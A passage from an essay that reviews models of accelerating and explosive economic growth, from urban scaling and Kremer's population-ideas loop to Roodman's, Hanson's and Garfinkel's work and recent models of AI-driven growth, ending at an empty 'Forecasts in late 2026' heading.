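If β is below 1, the city grows along an S-curve and stops. If β is exactly 1, it grows exponentially. If β is above 1, its population becomes infinite at a finite date, provided it starts above (R/Y₀)^(1/(β−1)). Below that size, the city shrinks. Of the models from this period, this one comes closest to a real phase transition, because it specifies critical values. The minimum size for growth is very sensitive to maintenance costs. With β = 1.1, a 10% rise in those costs relative to output multiplies it by 2.6.

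A growing city would run short of resources before the singularity and then stagnate or collapse. It can avoid this only through a major innovation, which changes the constants and starts a new cycle. The next singularity comes sooner because the city is larger. Bettencourt and colleagues conclude that people and institutions have to "adapt at a continually accelerating rate".

This is close to the claim that change outruns institutions, but the predicted acceleration is mild. By the paper's rough estimate, a city of one million has about 50 years before the singularity. With β = 1.1, a city of ten million would have about 40. If a city doubled in size during each cycle, each cycle would be only 7% shorter than the last. The model also predicts how often a city needs to innovate but doesn't measure how fast it can.

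The exponents are measured, but the growth equation also depends on two assumptions. One is that a city changes over time in the same way that large cities differ from small ones. *On the relation between transversal and longitudinal scaling in cities* tested this in a developing economy and found that exponents from comparing different cities are similar to those from following cities over time only under certain conditions. Larger American cities may have more patents per person partly because inventors move there. If so, doubling the population of every city would not have the same effect.

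The other assumption is that spare resources turn into more people. Von Foerster and his colleagues had made a similar one, and it failed when richer families had fewer children. Bettencourt and colleagues supported their model with New York's population, which had bursts of rapid growth at shorter and shorter intervals. But the city grew by about 12% between 1950 and 2020, from 7.9 million people to 8.8 million, while becoming far richer. The model gives no date for the world as a whole, and a city that passes its predicted date without trouble does not refute it, because any innovation can reset that date.

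A later model makes the role of innovation more explicit. If inventors create new technologies by combining pairs of existing ones, the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of technologies, which could produce hyperbolic growth. In *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks*, Solé, Amor and Valverde (2016) found that combination alone does not guarantee a singularity. The outcome also depends on how many earlier technologies each invention needs and how quickly old ones become useless. A singularity can occur when inventors keep drawing on old technologies, but only under some conditions.

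### From cities and markets to AI

*Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening* (2022) extends these models to a whole planet, which it treats as one connected city. The planet's civilisation eventually needs innovations faster than it can produce them, and either burns out or gives up unlimited growth. The paper offers this as a reason why astronomers have found no signs of other civilisations. The lack of signs has many other possible explanations, so it hardly tests the urban model.

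*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, which Sornette co-wrote, applies the language of regime change directly to AI. It argues that societies have always had conflicting goals but survived because decisions took time and a failure in one place often stayed there. Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, would speed up decisions and link economies and governments more tightly. Old conflicts would then surface faster than institutions could adapt, which might set off "phase-transition dynamics" and make people worse off.

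The mechanism is plausible and, unlike Good's, does not require machines to improve themselves. But Sornette and his co-authors argue for it in words and historical examples. They do not measure how tightly AI has linked institutions or say how tight a link would be dangerous, so their argument is weaker than both earlier models, which were at least fitted to data.

One of their examples even supports the opposite view. They use the COVID-19 pandemic to show how quickly moral rules can change. Democracies that had treated freedom of movement as a basic right confined whole populations to their homes within weeks. Some of those measures may have been mistakes, but governments and the public abandoned long-standing rules quickly once they saw an emergency.

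## What the long record of economic growth shows, 1993 to 2025

In Johansen and Sornette's equations, technology and capital drive each other towards a singularity, but the two physicists did not measure whether this was happening. The American economist Michael Kremer had already tested a similar feedback loop against a million years of population estimates in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Kremer's paper and the work that followed it are the main support for the view that economic history points to another burst of growth.

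### More people, more ideas

In Kremer's loop, a larger population has more inventors, and their ideas raise output. Until about 1800, the extra output mostly fed more people and did little to make them richer. The larger population then had still more ideas.

Ideas differ from other inputs because any number of people can use the same idea at once. Doubling a village's land, ploughs and farmers roughly doubles its harvest, while a better way to rotate crops can raise the harvest of every village that adopts it. Open Philanthropy's plain-language account of Roodman's research gives a worked example, which the table extends by one generation. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, equipment, skills and technology. In each generation, every input grows by as much as the economy was producing at the start of that generation.

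| Generation | Each input, including technology | Output | Output if technology stays at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 36 | 4 |
| 3 | 42 | 1,764 | 8 |

With fixed technology, output doubles every generation, which is exponential growth. When technology grows too, output rises 4-fold, then 9-fold, then 49-fold.

Kremer's version has fewer parts. Let A be the level of technology, P the population and Y output:

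Y = A·P^α

The exponent α is below 1 because land is scarce, so each extra farmer adds less output than the one before. Kremer assumed that population grows until output per person falls to subsistence level. P is then proportional to A^(1/(1−α)), so population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. If everyone has the same chance of a useful idea, the growth rate of technology is proportional to P. The growth rate of population is then also proportional to P, which is the general growth equation with B = 1. Von Foerster and his colleagues had found almost the same exponent but had only a loose theory of human coalitions to explain it.

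Kremer estimated B from the growth rates between successive population figures. Roodman cites two of these estimates, 1.03 and, with data up to 1960, 1.22.

Another of Kremer's tests compares places instead of dates. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from Eurasia and Africa, and from each other. If ideas come from people, the largest region should have advanced fastest. By about 1500, on Kremer's figures, Eurasia and Africa together had nearly five people per square kilometre, the Americas about 0.4 and Australia about 0.03. Tasmania's density is too uncertain to rank, but its people had simpler tools than those on the mainland. The people of Flinders Island died out thousands of years after the sea isolated them.

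This ranking can hold even with poor data. Modern estimates for Australia in 1788 run from 300,000 to 1.5 million people, a fivefold range, but the three large regions differ from one another by more than tenfold. However, the comparison has only a handful of cases, and they differ in other ways. Eurasia had more plants and animals that people could domesticate, and its east–west shape let crops spread through similar climates, as the geographer Jared Diamond has argued. The comparison supports a link between population and ideas but does not show how strongly growth responds to population size. Roodman considered estimating that response separately for each continent, but found the figures for the Americas before European contact too few and too uncertain.

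### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998; revised 2000), the American economist Robin Hanson interpreted the record as a few long periods of steady growth with rapid changes between them. He found that three exponential growth modes were a good fit for 54 estimates of world output going back to 2 million BC. For comparison, he added the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode, though it isn't a measure of output.

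| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 140 times |

If the next mode is faster than industry by one of these three ratios, the world economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson calculated that within six years of becoming noticeable, such a mode would increase output by a larger factor than all growth from 2 million BC to 2040. He was more cautious in the abstract of a later version, where he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

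In the model, a faster-growing sector starts small inside the old economy. If a sector makes up 1% of output and doubles every 15 years while the rest hardly grows, it will match the rest in about a century. Farming displaced hunting abruptly because both needed the same land and labour. Industry and farming helped each other, so the transition to industry was more gradual. Hanson suggests that a new mode of growth may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain threshold of size, density or technology, but we cannot tell from the data where the next threshold lies. If the industrial mode had ended after as much growth in output as the hunting or farming mode did, its successor would have arrived in 1976 or 1996.

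The forecast of a two-week doubling time also depends on the choice of model. Hanson fitted a simpler model, which adds the growth modes together, and its average error was 1.8%, against 1.7% for the one he preferred. The simpler model needs an extra mode between farming and industry, with a doubling time of 58 years. That makes the latest speed-up only about fourfold, and the next doubling time could be from about three weeks to four years. Hanson's *Long-Run Growth Trends* (June 1998) had given a range of one month to four years, with the transition perhaps within 50 years. His *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, from the same month, looked at the supply and demand of investment instead and put fast growth about a century and a half away. Hanson found it hard to see how any single technology could bring it sooner.

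In Hanson's preferred model, the industrial mode overtakes the farming mode in 2020, when the equations imply growth of about 5.7% a year and rising. The world economy actually grew by 3.7% a year from 2000 to 2019. Hanson derived his two-week figure from a doubling time of 6.3 years, but the world economy has never grown that fast.

One of Hanson's earliest data points is also doubtful. He took his figure of half a million people around 750,000 BC from a 1984 paper. Roodman multiplied the paper's figures for population density and inhabited area and got 9.65 million, more than twice the usual estimate for 10,000 BC. When Roodman wrote to the paper's author, the author readily assumed that it contained an error.

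### Roodman's noisy acceleration

Roodman fitted a single process to the whole period from 10,000 BC to 2019. The core of the model is

g = s·y^B

where g is the growth rate of gross world product, y is its level and s is a constant. This is the general growth equation divided by y. Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of output then makes growth 2^0.55, or 1.46, times faster, so an economy that grew by 2% a year would grow by 2.9% after one doubling and 4.3% after two. Each doubling takes 68% as long as the one before, and all the remaining doublings together take only about three times as long as the next.

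Roodman added random shocks and let their effects carry forward. A plague shrinks the economy, which then grows more slowly, so one plague can delay all later growth. In twenty simulated histories starting from 10,000 BC, one economy exploded by 3000 BC, while others still had not by AD 5000.

Starting from output in 2019, half the simulated paths reach infinity by 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way for that date. The chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69, but only if the equation is correct and stays correct. The next table shows how the result changes with the data.

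| Data | B | Median date of explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Output from 10,000 BC to 2019 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| Same, with the earliest figures cut by up to 63% | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Same, with the earliest figures raised up to 2.7-fold | 0.62 | 2043 |
| Output from 1 million BC, yearly figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Output from 10,000 BC to 2000 only | 0.60 | 2031 |
| World population from 10,000 BC | about 0.5 | 2175 |

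Large errors in the ancient figures hardly change the forecast date if they are all in the same direction, but recent growth changes it much more. With data up to 2000, the median forecast was 2031. Adding 19 more years of data pushed it back 16 years, to 2047. A delay almost as long as the time that passed is a sign that the predicted acceleration isn't happening.

Roodman's own checks support this. He fitted the model only to earlier data and compared each new figure with the range of simulated outcomes. If the model were right, the real figures would be scattered evenly across that range. Instead, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above at least 90% of the simulations, so the industrial revolution was a bigger break than the model predicts. From 1960 onward the figures fall steadily lower in the range, and those for 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2019 are all low. The simple curve that reaches infinity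 in 2047 implies growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019 and a rise in output of about 55% from 2019 to 2025, but output actually rose by about 20%.

Roodman does not dismiss the model for this reason, because he thinks steady growth is what needs explaining. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, and the standard economic model, developed by Robert Solow in the 1950s, produces steady growth only because it assumes that technology improves at a steady rate. Models in which output feeds back into technology, as it does when rich countries pay for research, almost never settle into constant growth. The argument shows that economists lack a good theory of steady growth, but they have observed it for two centuries, and a forecast has to account for that.

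### Garfinkel's objections

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, disputes that growth was accelerating at all before the industrial revolution. He found very little support for what he called the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis, the claim that the growth rate rose roughly in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century.

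Part of the problem is poor data. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Garfinkel also examined archaeological estimates, which infer population changes from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains in a region. These often show a burst of growth around the time people took up intensive farming, with no clear acceleration afterwards. But he thought there was a one-in-three chance that such data cannot distinguish between the two readings at all.

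He also objects that the results of these fits depend mostly on the industrial revolution, when everyone agrees that growth sped up. A curve fitted to data that include the speed-up will show a B above zero even if growth had been steady for the previous ten thousand years. When Garfinkel used only population figures from before 1700, the plausible range for B was about −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes steady exponential growth, where B is 0, and excludes Kremer's value of 1. Roodman's 0.55 is just above the range, but it describes output rather than population. Garfinkel himself gives this result little weight because the data are so poor.

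Garfinkel thinks a one-off change explains the record at least as well. Farming societies got nearly all their energy from plants and animals, few people could read, and organised research hardly existed. As an example of how this could have changed, he describes the economic historian Robert Allen's account of Britain. Trade raised English wages, which made labour-saving machines worth building, and cheap coal made them affordable to run. Once engineers had improved the machines enough, they became profitable in other countries too.

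Garfinkel calls this kind of change a phase transition. Allen's account partly justifies the term because it contains a possible control parameter, the price of labour relative to coal. Where wages are low enough, hiring workers is cheaper than building an engine, so nobody has a reason to develop one. But neither Allen's account nor Garfinkel's argument includes a critical value, and the change took several generations.

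Roodman's main objection, made in the comments, was that Garfinkel had mostly tested the wrong value of B. Kremer's theory implies a B of 1, but any B above 0 makes growth accelerate and leads to a singularity if it continues, so evidence against a B of 1 is not evidence against acceleration. Garfinkel called this "a completely valid criticism" and said he had partly mixed up the two tests.

Roodman also complained that neither side could say how well a theory fitted the data without a precise account of the errors. Any curve fits if the errors can be anything. If a curve is wrong, its errors usually follow a pattern, such as many years in a row when the real figure is above the curve. His own model's errors follow such a pattern around the industrial revolution, and he told Garfinkel that growth may well have accelerated in separate episodes.

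The AI researcher Paul Christiano also defended continuous acceleration. He argued that a model with three separate growth rates should fit better than Roodman's even if it is wrong, because it has more adjustable parameters. He said it also fits badly after 1500, when growth rose over several centuries instead of jumping. Garfinkel answered that a transition can be slow and uneven, especially when it spreads from country to country. He added that maize and potatoes from the Americas had raised populations elsewhere after 1500, a stroke of luck that could happen only once.

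### The population of the world in AD 1

Christiano conceded to Garfinkel that the case for acceleration before 1500 depends heavily on how many people were alive in AD 1. An error of 50% in that figure could determine whether the data show acceleration. Suppose the economy grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700. If it had grown at the same rate for the previous 10,000 years, it would have expanded 13,000-fold, which is far too much, so growth must have sped up. But if it only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives about 100-fold growth, which is much easier to believe.

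That figure usually comes from the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy, a psychiatrist who compiled historical atlases, and Richard Jones. In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (2021), the Yale economic historian Timothy Guinnane examined how they arrived at their numbers and found little more than guesses for most countries before 1500. McEvedy and Jones were open about this. They wrote of north-west Africa before the nineteenth century that "there is really nothing on which to base any calculations", but they gave population figures for the region anyway.

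Some of the guesses are suspiciously regular. Austria gains exactly 250,000 people every fifty years from 1650 to 1800, and more than a third of all countries grow by the same amount between AD 1 and 1000. McEvedy and Jones also justify a world total for AD 1 below the usual estimate by saying that it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" they expected. Guinnane quotes other scholars who call this dangerously circular. If the figure was chosen to fit a curve, researchers can't use it to find out which curve population followed.

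The choice of population estimate makes a large difference. McEvedy and Jones put the world's population at about 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. Other estimates for AD 1 are often 250 million or more. The table uses McEvedy and Jones's figures for 10,000 BC and 1500 and changes only the one for AD 1.

| Population in AD 1 | Doubling time, 10,000 BC to AD 1 | Doubling time, AD 1 to 1500 |
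|---|---|---|
| 170 million | 1,850 years | 1,130 years |
| 270 million | 1,650 years | 2,300 years |

Growth sped up after AD 1 if the lower figure is used, but slowed down if the higher one is used. Roodman's robustness checks do not cover this case, because they moved all the ancient figures up or down together.

Output estimates have the same problem as population estimates. The economic historian Angus Maddison, who produced the standard long-run estimates of world output, relied extensively on McEvedy and Jones for the centuries before 1500. He changed only 23% of their country figures for the year 1000. Roodman combined Maddison's numbers with those of McEvedy and Jones and assumed an income of $400 a person in 10,000 BC. Between the few dates with income estimates, he let income rise and fall with population. As a result, his world income per person drops slightly after the Black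 Death, from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, although historians think that survivors in Europe became richer. His output series before 1500 is therefore largely a population series multiplied by assumed income per person. Researchers who reach similar results from nominally different data sets have often started from the same guesses.

### When English productivity began to grow

England has much better records, including wages from the thirteenth century onwards, but wages alone are a poor guide to technology. When plague killed a large part of the population in the fourteenth century, each surviving worker had more land and could earn more without any improvement in technology. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) accounts for such population changes in estimating productivity, or output from given amounts of land, labour and capital. It finds no growth in English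 productivity between 1250 and 1600, then growth of 2% a decade until 1800 and 5% a decade between 1810 and 1860. Productivity would double in about 350 years at the 2% rate and 140 years at the 5% rate.

Every version of the paper dates the start of productivity growth to 1600, but the estimated rate has varied. The first draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021), gave a rate of 4% a decade after 1600, and a 2023 draft by Bouscasse and colleagues gave 3%.

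England's three and a half centuries without growth are hard to reconcile with a smooth feedback loop, which predicts slow progress instead of none. England alone can't refute a theory about the whole world, because it was small and could have missed advances made elsewhere. But measures of income per person show a similar pattern. Roodman's model fit world income per person and French income much worse than it fit total output. The typical simulated economy exploded before 6600 BC, because the model could not reproduce thousands of years of near-stagnation followed by a takeoff.

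Still, English productivity growth rose in stages rather than in one sudden jump. It began two centuries before the steam age and then more than doubled. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute much of the rise in output growth during the industrial revolution to the falling importance of land. A farm economy soon runs short of land as its population grows, but factories need little space, so population growth held back income less as industry expanded. Part of the acceleration therefore came from the one-time removal of this limit.

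In England at least, productivity started to rise before the political reforms that some economists credit with making the country rich. Growth began almost a century before the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which strengthened Parliament against the king.

### Evidence for another transition

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had used Roodman's projection to argue that this could be the most important century in history. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky (2021) wrote that he thought most of this argument would survive even if better data ruled out steady acceleration. Growth today is far faster than in the farming era, which was probably faster than in the hunting era. If these were separate growth modes, another could follow, and Hanson's extrapolation also puts it within about a century. Karnofsky admitted that there is little reason to think growth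 modes must follow a regular pattern, and that his case would be somewhat weaker without steady acceleration.

That seems right about the possibility of another transition, but it seems to give the predicted date too much credit. Hanson's timing comes from two or three earlier transitions, and Roodman's comes from an acceleration that has not continued since the 1960s. Garfinkel suggested that someone who knew only that growth had jumped twice should put the chance of at least one more jump above 50%, but he gave no deadline. Hunting dominated for about two million years and farming for several thousand, so a third jump could be a long way off and still fit the pattern.

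The record counts against treating growth of around 3% a year as a law of nature. On Roodman's equation, growth became about 370 times faster between 10,000 BC and 2019, and even a tenth of that would be an enormous change. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* describes an "ignorance perspective" for people who trust none of the detailed models. Such people know that growth has sped up greatly before but not exactly why, so they should give some probability to its happening again. This supports taking explosive growth seriously, but it doesn't establish whether the probability is 5% or 50%.

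Accelerating growth does not have to end in abundance. Roodman added natural resources to one simulation, and the economy used them up faster as it grew. Output climbed towards the usual explosion, then fell almost to zero when the resources ran out. He did not offer this as a forecast, partly because people in the model never change their behaviour when resources run short. He concluded more broadly that economies with this kind of feedback are unstable and could collapse as well as take off.

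Extra output also no longer leads to larger families, so the feedback loop has lost one of its links. Rich countries have partly made up for this by educating more people and paying more of them to do research, but they can't keep raising the share of researchers forever. As Scott Alexander suggested, AI that could do research might restore the link. No earlier period had anything comparable, so the historical record can't show how fast growth would then be.

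## Whether AI would make growth explosive, 2017 to 2026

AI could restore the feedback loop between output and ideas, which broke when richer families began to have fewer children. Companies can build as many computers as they can pay for. If AI systems did the work of researchers, companies could use extra output to buy more AI systems, whose ideas would raise output again.

*Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021) defines explosive growth as 30% a year. At that rate the world economy would double every two or three years instead of every 20 to 30. Whether AI could cause this depends mainly on the size of the gains from additional research and how much of the economy's work machines can do.

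### Returns to research effort

The returns to research effort, r, are the number of times technology doubles when research effort doubles once. If r is 0.5, doubling the effort eventually makes technology about 41% better. A common equation for this is

dA/dt = c·A^(1−d)·R^λ

Here A is the level of technology, R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers partly duplicate each other's work, and d measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The returns r equal λ/d.

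Suppose machines do all the research, and their research effort rises in proportion to A. Replacing R with A gives a growth rate of c·A^(λ−d), which rises over time only if λ is greater than d, meaning r is above 1. With λ = 1, each doubling of technology takes twice as long as the last if r is 0.5, equally long if r is 1, and 71% as long if r is 2. Chan and colleagues use the r = 1 threshold for AI research.

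In the economy as a whole, machines also produce goods, including more machines. Let m be the percentage by which output rises when there are 1% more machines and technology stays the same. A 1% increase in machines then raises output by m% directly and eventually by another r% through better technology. Growth accelerates if

r + m > 1

because output then grows faster than the stock of machines and can pay for an even faster expansion. If the sum is below 1, each round of investment adds less than the last and the loop dies down.

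### Three models of an AI economy

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat AI as the latest stage of an automation process that began with the spinning jenny. They distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In the first, the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite at every date. This happens if machines do all the work of producing goods while technology improves at a steady rate. In the second, output becomes infinite at a finite date. This can happen if machines do all the research, even if people still make all the goods. When people make all the goods, m is 0, so the second kind of explosion requires r to be above 1.

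An explosion of the second kind may not require full automation. In another of their examples, machines do half the tasks in production and half in research. If output rises in proportion to technology, r is 1 and m is 0.5 with their illustrative numbers, so growth explodes. The original proof contained a mistake, but the economist Philip Trammell has since given a correct one.

That result assumes that plenty of one task can make up fairly well for a shortage of another. If tasks are harder to substitute, Aghion and colleagues find that the tasks still done by people hold back growth until machines can do everything. In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Automation approaches 100%, yet growth settles at about 2% a year and workers still earn around two-thirds of all income.

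*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that r is about 0.32 for the American economy. The condition then requires m to be above 0.68. Economists often estimate m from the share of income that goes to the owners of machines and other capital, which is about a third. The sum of r and m is therefore well below 1 today, but m might come close to 1 if AI could do every job.

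This is the nearest thing in growth economics to a phase transition. The control parameter is m, which rises as machines learn to do more of the work, and the critical value is about 0.68. Growth would accelerate gradually once m crossed that value. With r at 0.32 and m at 1, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 25%, so an economy starting at 3% annual growth would need more than ninety years to reach 30%.

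Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that growth could become explosive much sooner, without any improvement in technology, if AI let companies copy workers cheaply enough. If a human brain does about 10^15 calculations per second, the hardware to match it cost roughly $15,000 at 2023 prices. An AI system that ran on this hardware and produced as much as an average American worker would pay for itself very quickly. In their model, output then grows by more than 30% a year if society invests at least a fifth of it, which many countries already do. But if the brain does ten times as many calculations, the hardware costs $150,000, and society would have to invest everything it produced to grow that fast. The estimate also leaves out the cost of robots.

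Davidson, who wrote a longer report for Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy), surveyed many growth models. Most of them predict explosive growth once machines can substitute very well for people. He put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 30%, allowing for the possibility that nobody builds such AI. He wrote that on a different day he might have said anything from 15% to 60%. He gave about 40% to growth below 1.5% a year and most of the rest to growth much like today's. Erdil and Besiroglu gave about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century.

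Most economists seemed not to expect explosive growth. In a survey that Davidson cites, every expert was 90% confident that growth in output per person would average less than 5% a year up to 2100. The researchers showed the experts growth data only for the twentieth century and didn't ask about advanced AI, so their answers are weak evidence about what would happen if machines could do all human work.

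### Why harder ideas might not stop it

One of the best-documented objections is that research productivity has fallen. Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.

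Aghion and colleagues compare this to fishing. If researchers have already caught the easy fish, a better fisherman doesn't add more to the pond. But they point out that one cause of the decline is that each generation of scientists has more to learn before it can add anything new. AI would help with this, because it might absorb far more of that knowledge than any person.

Falling research productivity doesn't rule out accelerating growth, because r already includes it. From 1971 to 2014 the number of transistors doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled only about four times, so r was roughly 5, far above 1, even though each doubling was harder than the last. Chip progress still didn't become self-accelerating, because people did most of the research and doubling the number of transistors didn't double the amount of research done.

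For the whole economy, r is much lower, and Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation depends on machines doing most of the work in production too. Their margin is fairly comfortable if m approaches 1. It would shrink if land, energy or other inputs that are hard to increase mattered a lot, or if r fell as research continued. Nobody has measured either value in an economy run by AI, so the estimates extrapolate beyond the data.

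### How much a bottleneck holds back

Suppose a job consists of ten tasks that take an hour each, and AI makes nine of them instant. The job still takes an hour, so it gets done only ten times as fast. A better AI would make no further difference until it could do the tenth task.

In an economy, the effect also depends on how well plenty of one thing makes up for a shortage of another. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ. At 0, tasks are useful only in fixed proportions, as in the ten-hour job. If people still have to do a fraction f of all tasks, and they all move to those tasks while machines do an unlimited amount of the others, output rises by a factor of

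(1/f)^(1/(1−σ))

for any σ below 1. The table shows the result for different values.

| Share of tasks people still do | σ = 0 | σ = 1/3 | σ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 times | 8 times | 16 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 32 times | 100 times |
| 1% | 100 times | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |

Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for substitution between capital and labour in the United States, so the last column would be the best guide. If output rose a hundredfold within about 17 years, growth would average 30% a year, even though people still did a tenth of the tasks. The same rise over fifty years would mean less than 10% a year. Bottlenecks therefore limit how far output can rise, but whether growth becomes explosive also depends on how quickly automation spreads.

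These figures are upper limits, because no machine can do an unlimited amount of anything. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that all the world's computers in 2023 could have run at most 100 million simulated workers, far fewer than the number of human workers. An elasticity economists measured from past machines may also not hold for the last tasks that people do.

### Weak links in the American economy

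Charles Jones, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, has since studied past automation to learn how tight these bottlenecks are. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) examined the main sectors of the American economy in a model where each depends on its "weak links", the essential tasks that improve slowly. They found that machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people at the same kinds of task. At that rate, a machine that starts out as productive as a worker is about twice as productive after 25 years. Automation raises growth mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. It accounts for around half of past economic growth, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026).

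Jones and Tonetti also simulated future growth, and two critics emphasize very different results. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites a simulation in which output is only 4% higher by 2040, which is less than 0.3% a year in extra growth, and a growth explosion may not be noticeable until after 2100. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) focuses on the fastest scenario, in which the machines used for every task improve as quickly as computer chips have and growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, because automation could happen earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume.

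The difference between those simulations comes mostly from assumptions about how quickly machines will improve and take over new tasks, and past data can't settle either. The data do show that enormous progress at one task may do little for the economy. Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), points out that a desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s. Its user is not 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide what to calculate and act on the answer.

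AI might differ from earlier computers here, since it can increasingly make decisions too. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls it "distinctly possible" that growth will accelerate, even though the American economy has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. He expects weak links to delay the acceleration rather than prevent it.

### Thorstad's case against the singularity

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. An economy of AI workers no cleverer than humans could still grow explosively, so his view of intelligence is compatible with Erdil and Besiroglu's view of output.

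Thorstad argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that its supporters have not produced it. He criticises Chalmers for relying on one example, the gap between the computing pioneer Alan Turing and an average person. At most, the example shows that a small advantage in ability led to a large advance at one moment, when the field was new and easy discoveries remained. It doesn't show that the same would hold through many rounds of self-improvement.

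He also finds a historical mistake in *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom asked readers to suppose that a system's capacity had doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort, which would mean that improvement gets easier as systems get better. But the effort that went into chips rose 18-fold. Bostrom's example therefore doesn't support an explosion in which improvement gets easier. A less extreme explosion needs only an r above 1, which is possible even if improvement gets harder.

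Two more of Thorstad's reasons for doubt are bottlenecks and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. A fourth is that physical limits will slow progress, as they have slowed the shrinking of transistors, whose parts are now only about ten times as wide as an atom. But such limits may be far off for the economy. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the Earth receives about a thousand times as much solar power as people use, and that towns and cities cover only about 1.5% of habitable land. If those were the only limits, the economy could grow roughly a hundredfold, which would take about 17 years at 30% a year.

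Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, in which exponential increases in computing power led to only linear gains in performance.

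The chess and Go results are weaker evidence than they look, because players' ratings in those games are logarithmic. A lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, and 800 points means about a hundred to one. A steady gain in points is therefore an exponential gain in the odds of winning. That objection doesn't apply to weather forecasts, where the error in degrees matters directly. For an intelligence explosion, the more useful measure is how much research a system can do, which could be very different from its score on any test.

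Thorstad's critique works well against the claim that an intelligence explosion follows logically from building one clever machine. It is weaker as a reason to think an explosion very unlikely, because his objections mostly concern how long acceleration could last. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report mainly by Google DeepMind researchers, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) cite him when they call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption. They add that nobody yet knows when such growth would start to slow.

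### What output and productivity show so far

World output grew by a little over 3% in 2025, and American output by a little over 2%. American workers' output per hour has risen by about 2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with about 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. But productivity grew faster than this during the internet boom around 2000, and part of the recent rise came before companies used much AI. No economy is growing at anywhere near 30% a year. Even China sustained only about 10% in the decades when it was catching up with richer countries.

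The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that computing was about to make growth explode, such as productivity and wages rising faster and faster and capital receiving a growing share of income. He devised seven tests and ran them on American data up to 2014. In Coefficient Giving's summary, five showed no movement towards an explosion, and the other two showed movement so slow that the explosion would not come until about 2100. Davidson took these results as a reason to expect no explosion before 2040, but they hardly changed his view of the second half of the century.

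Growth figures could look ordinary even if explosive growth were only a few years away. An AI sector that made up 0.1% of the economy and doubled every year would add 0.1 percentage points to growth in the first year, 0.2 in the second and 0.4 in the third, all well within the usual ups and downs. It would add about three points in the sixth year and more than twenty in the ninth.

Fast growth in one sector does not by itself predict explosive growth in the whole economy, because the sector's prices can fall as its output rises. Farms and factories have become far more productive, but their share of the economy has shrunk as their products got cheaper. The same could happen to AI. If software makes up 2% of an economy and σ is 1/2, even an infinite supply of it would raise total output by only about 2%. A better warning sign would be AI's share of total spending rising for years while its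 price fell, since that would mean buyers kept finding valuable new uses for it.

The current figures therefore show that a growth explosion has not begun, and they are evidence against models that predicted faster growth by now, such as Roodman's. They can't show what would happen if machines did most research and production, because no one has tried that.

### Forecasts in late 2026

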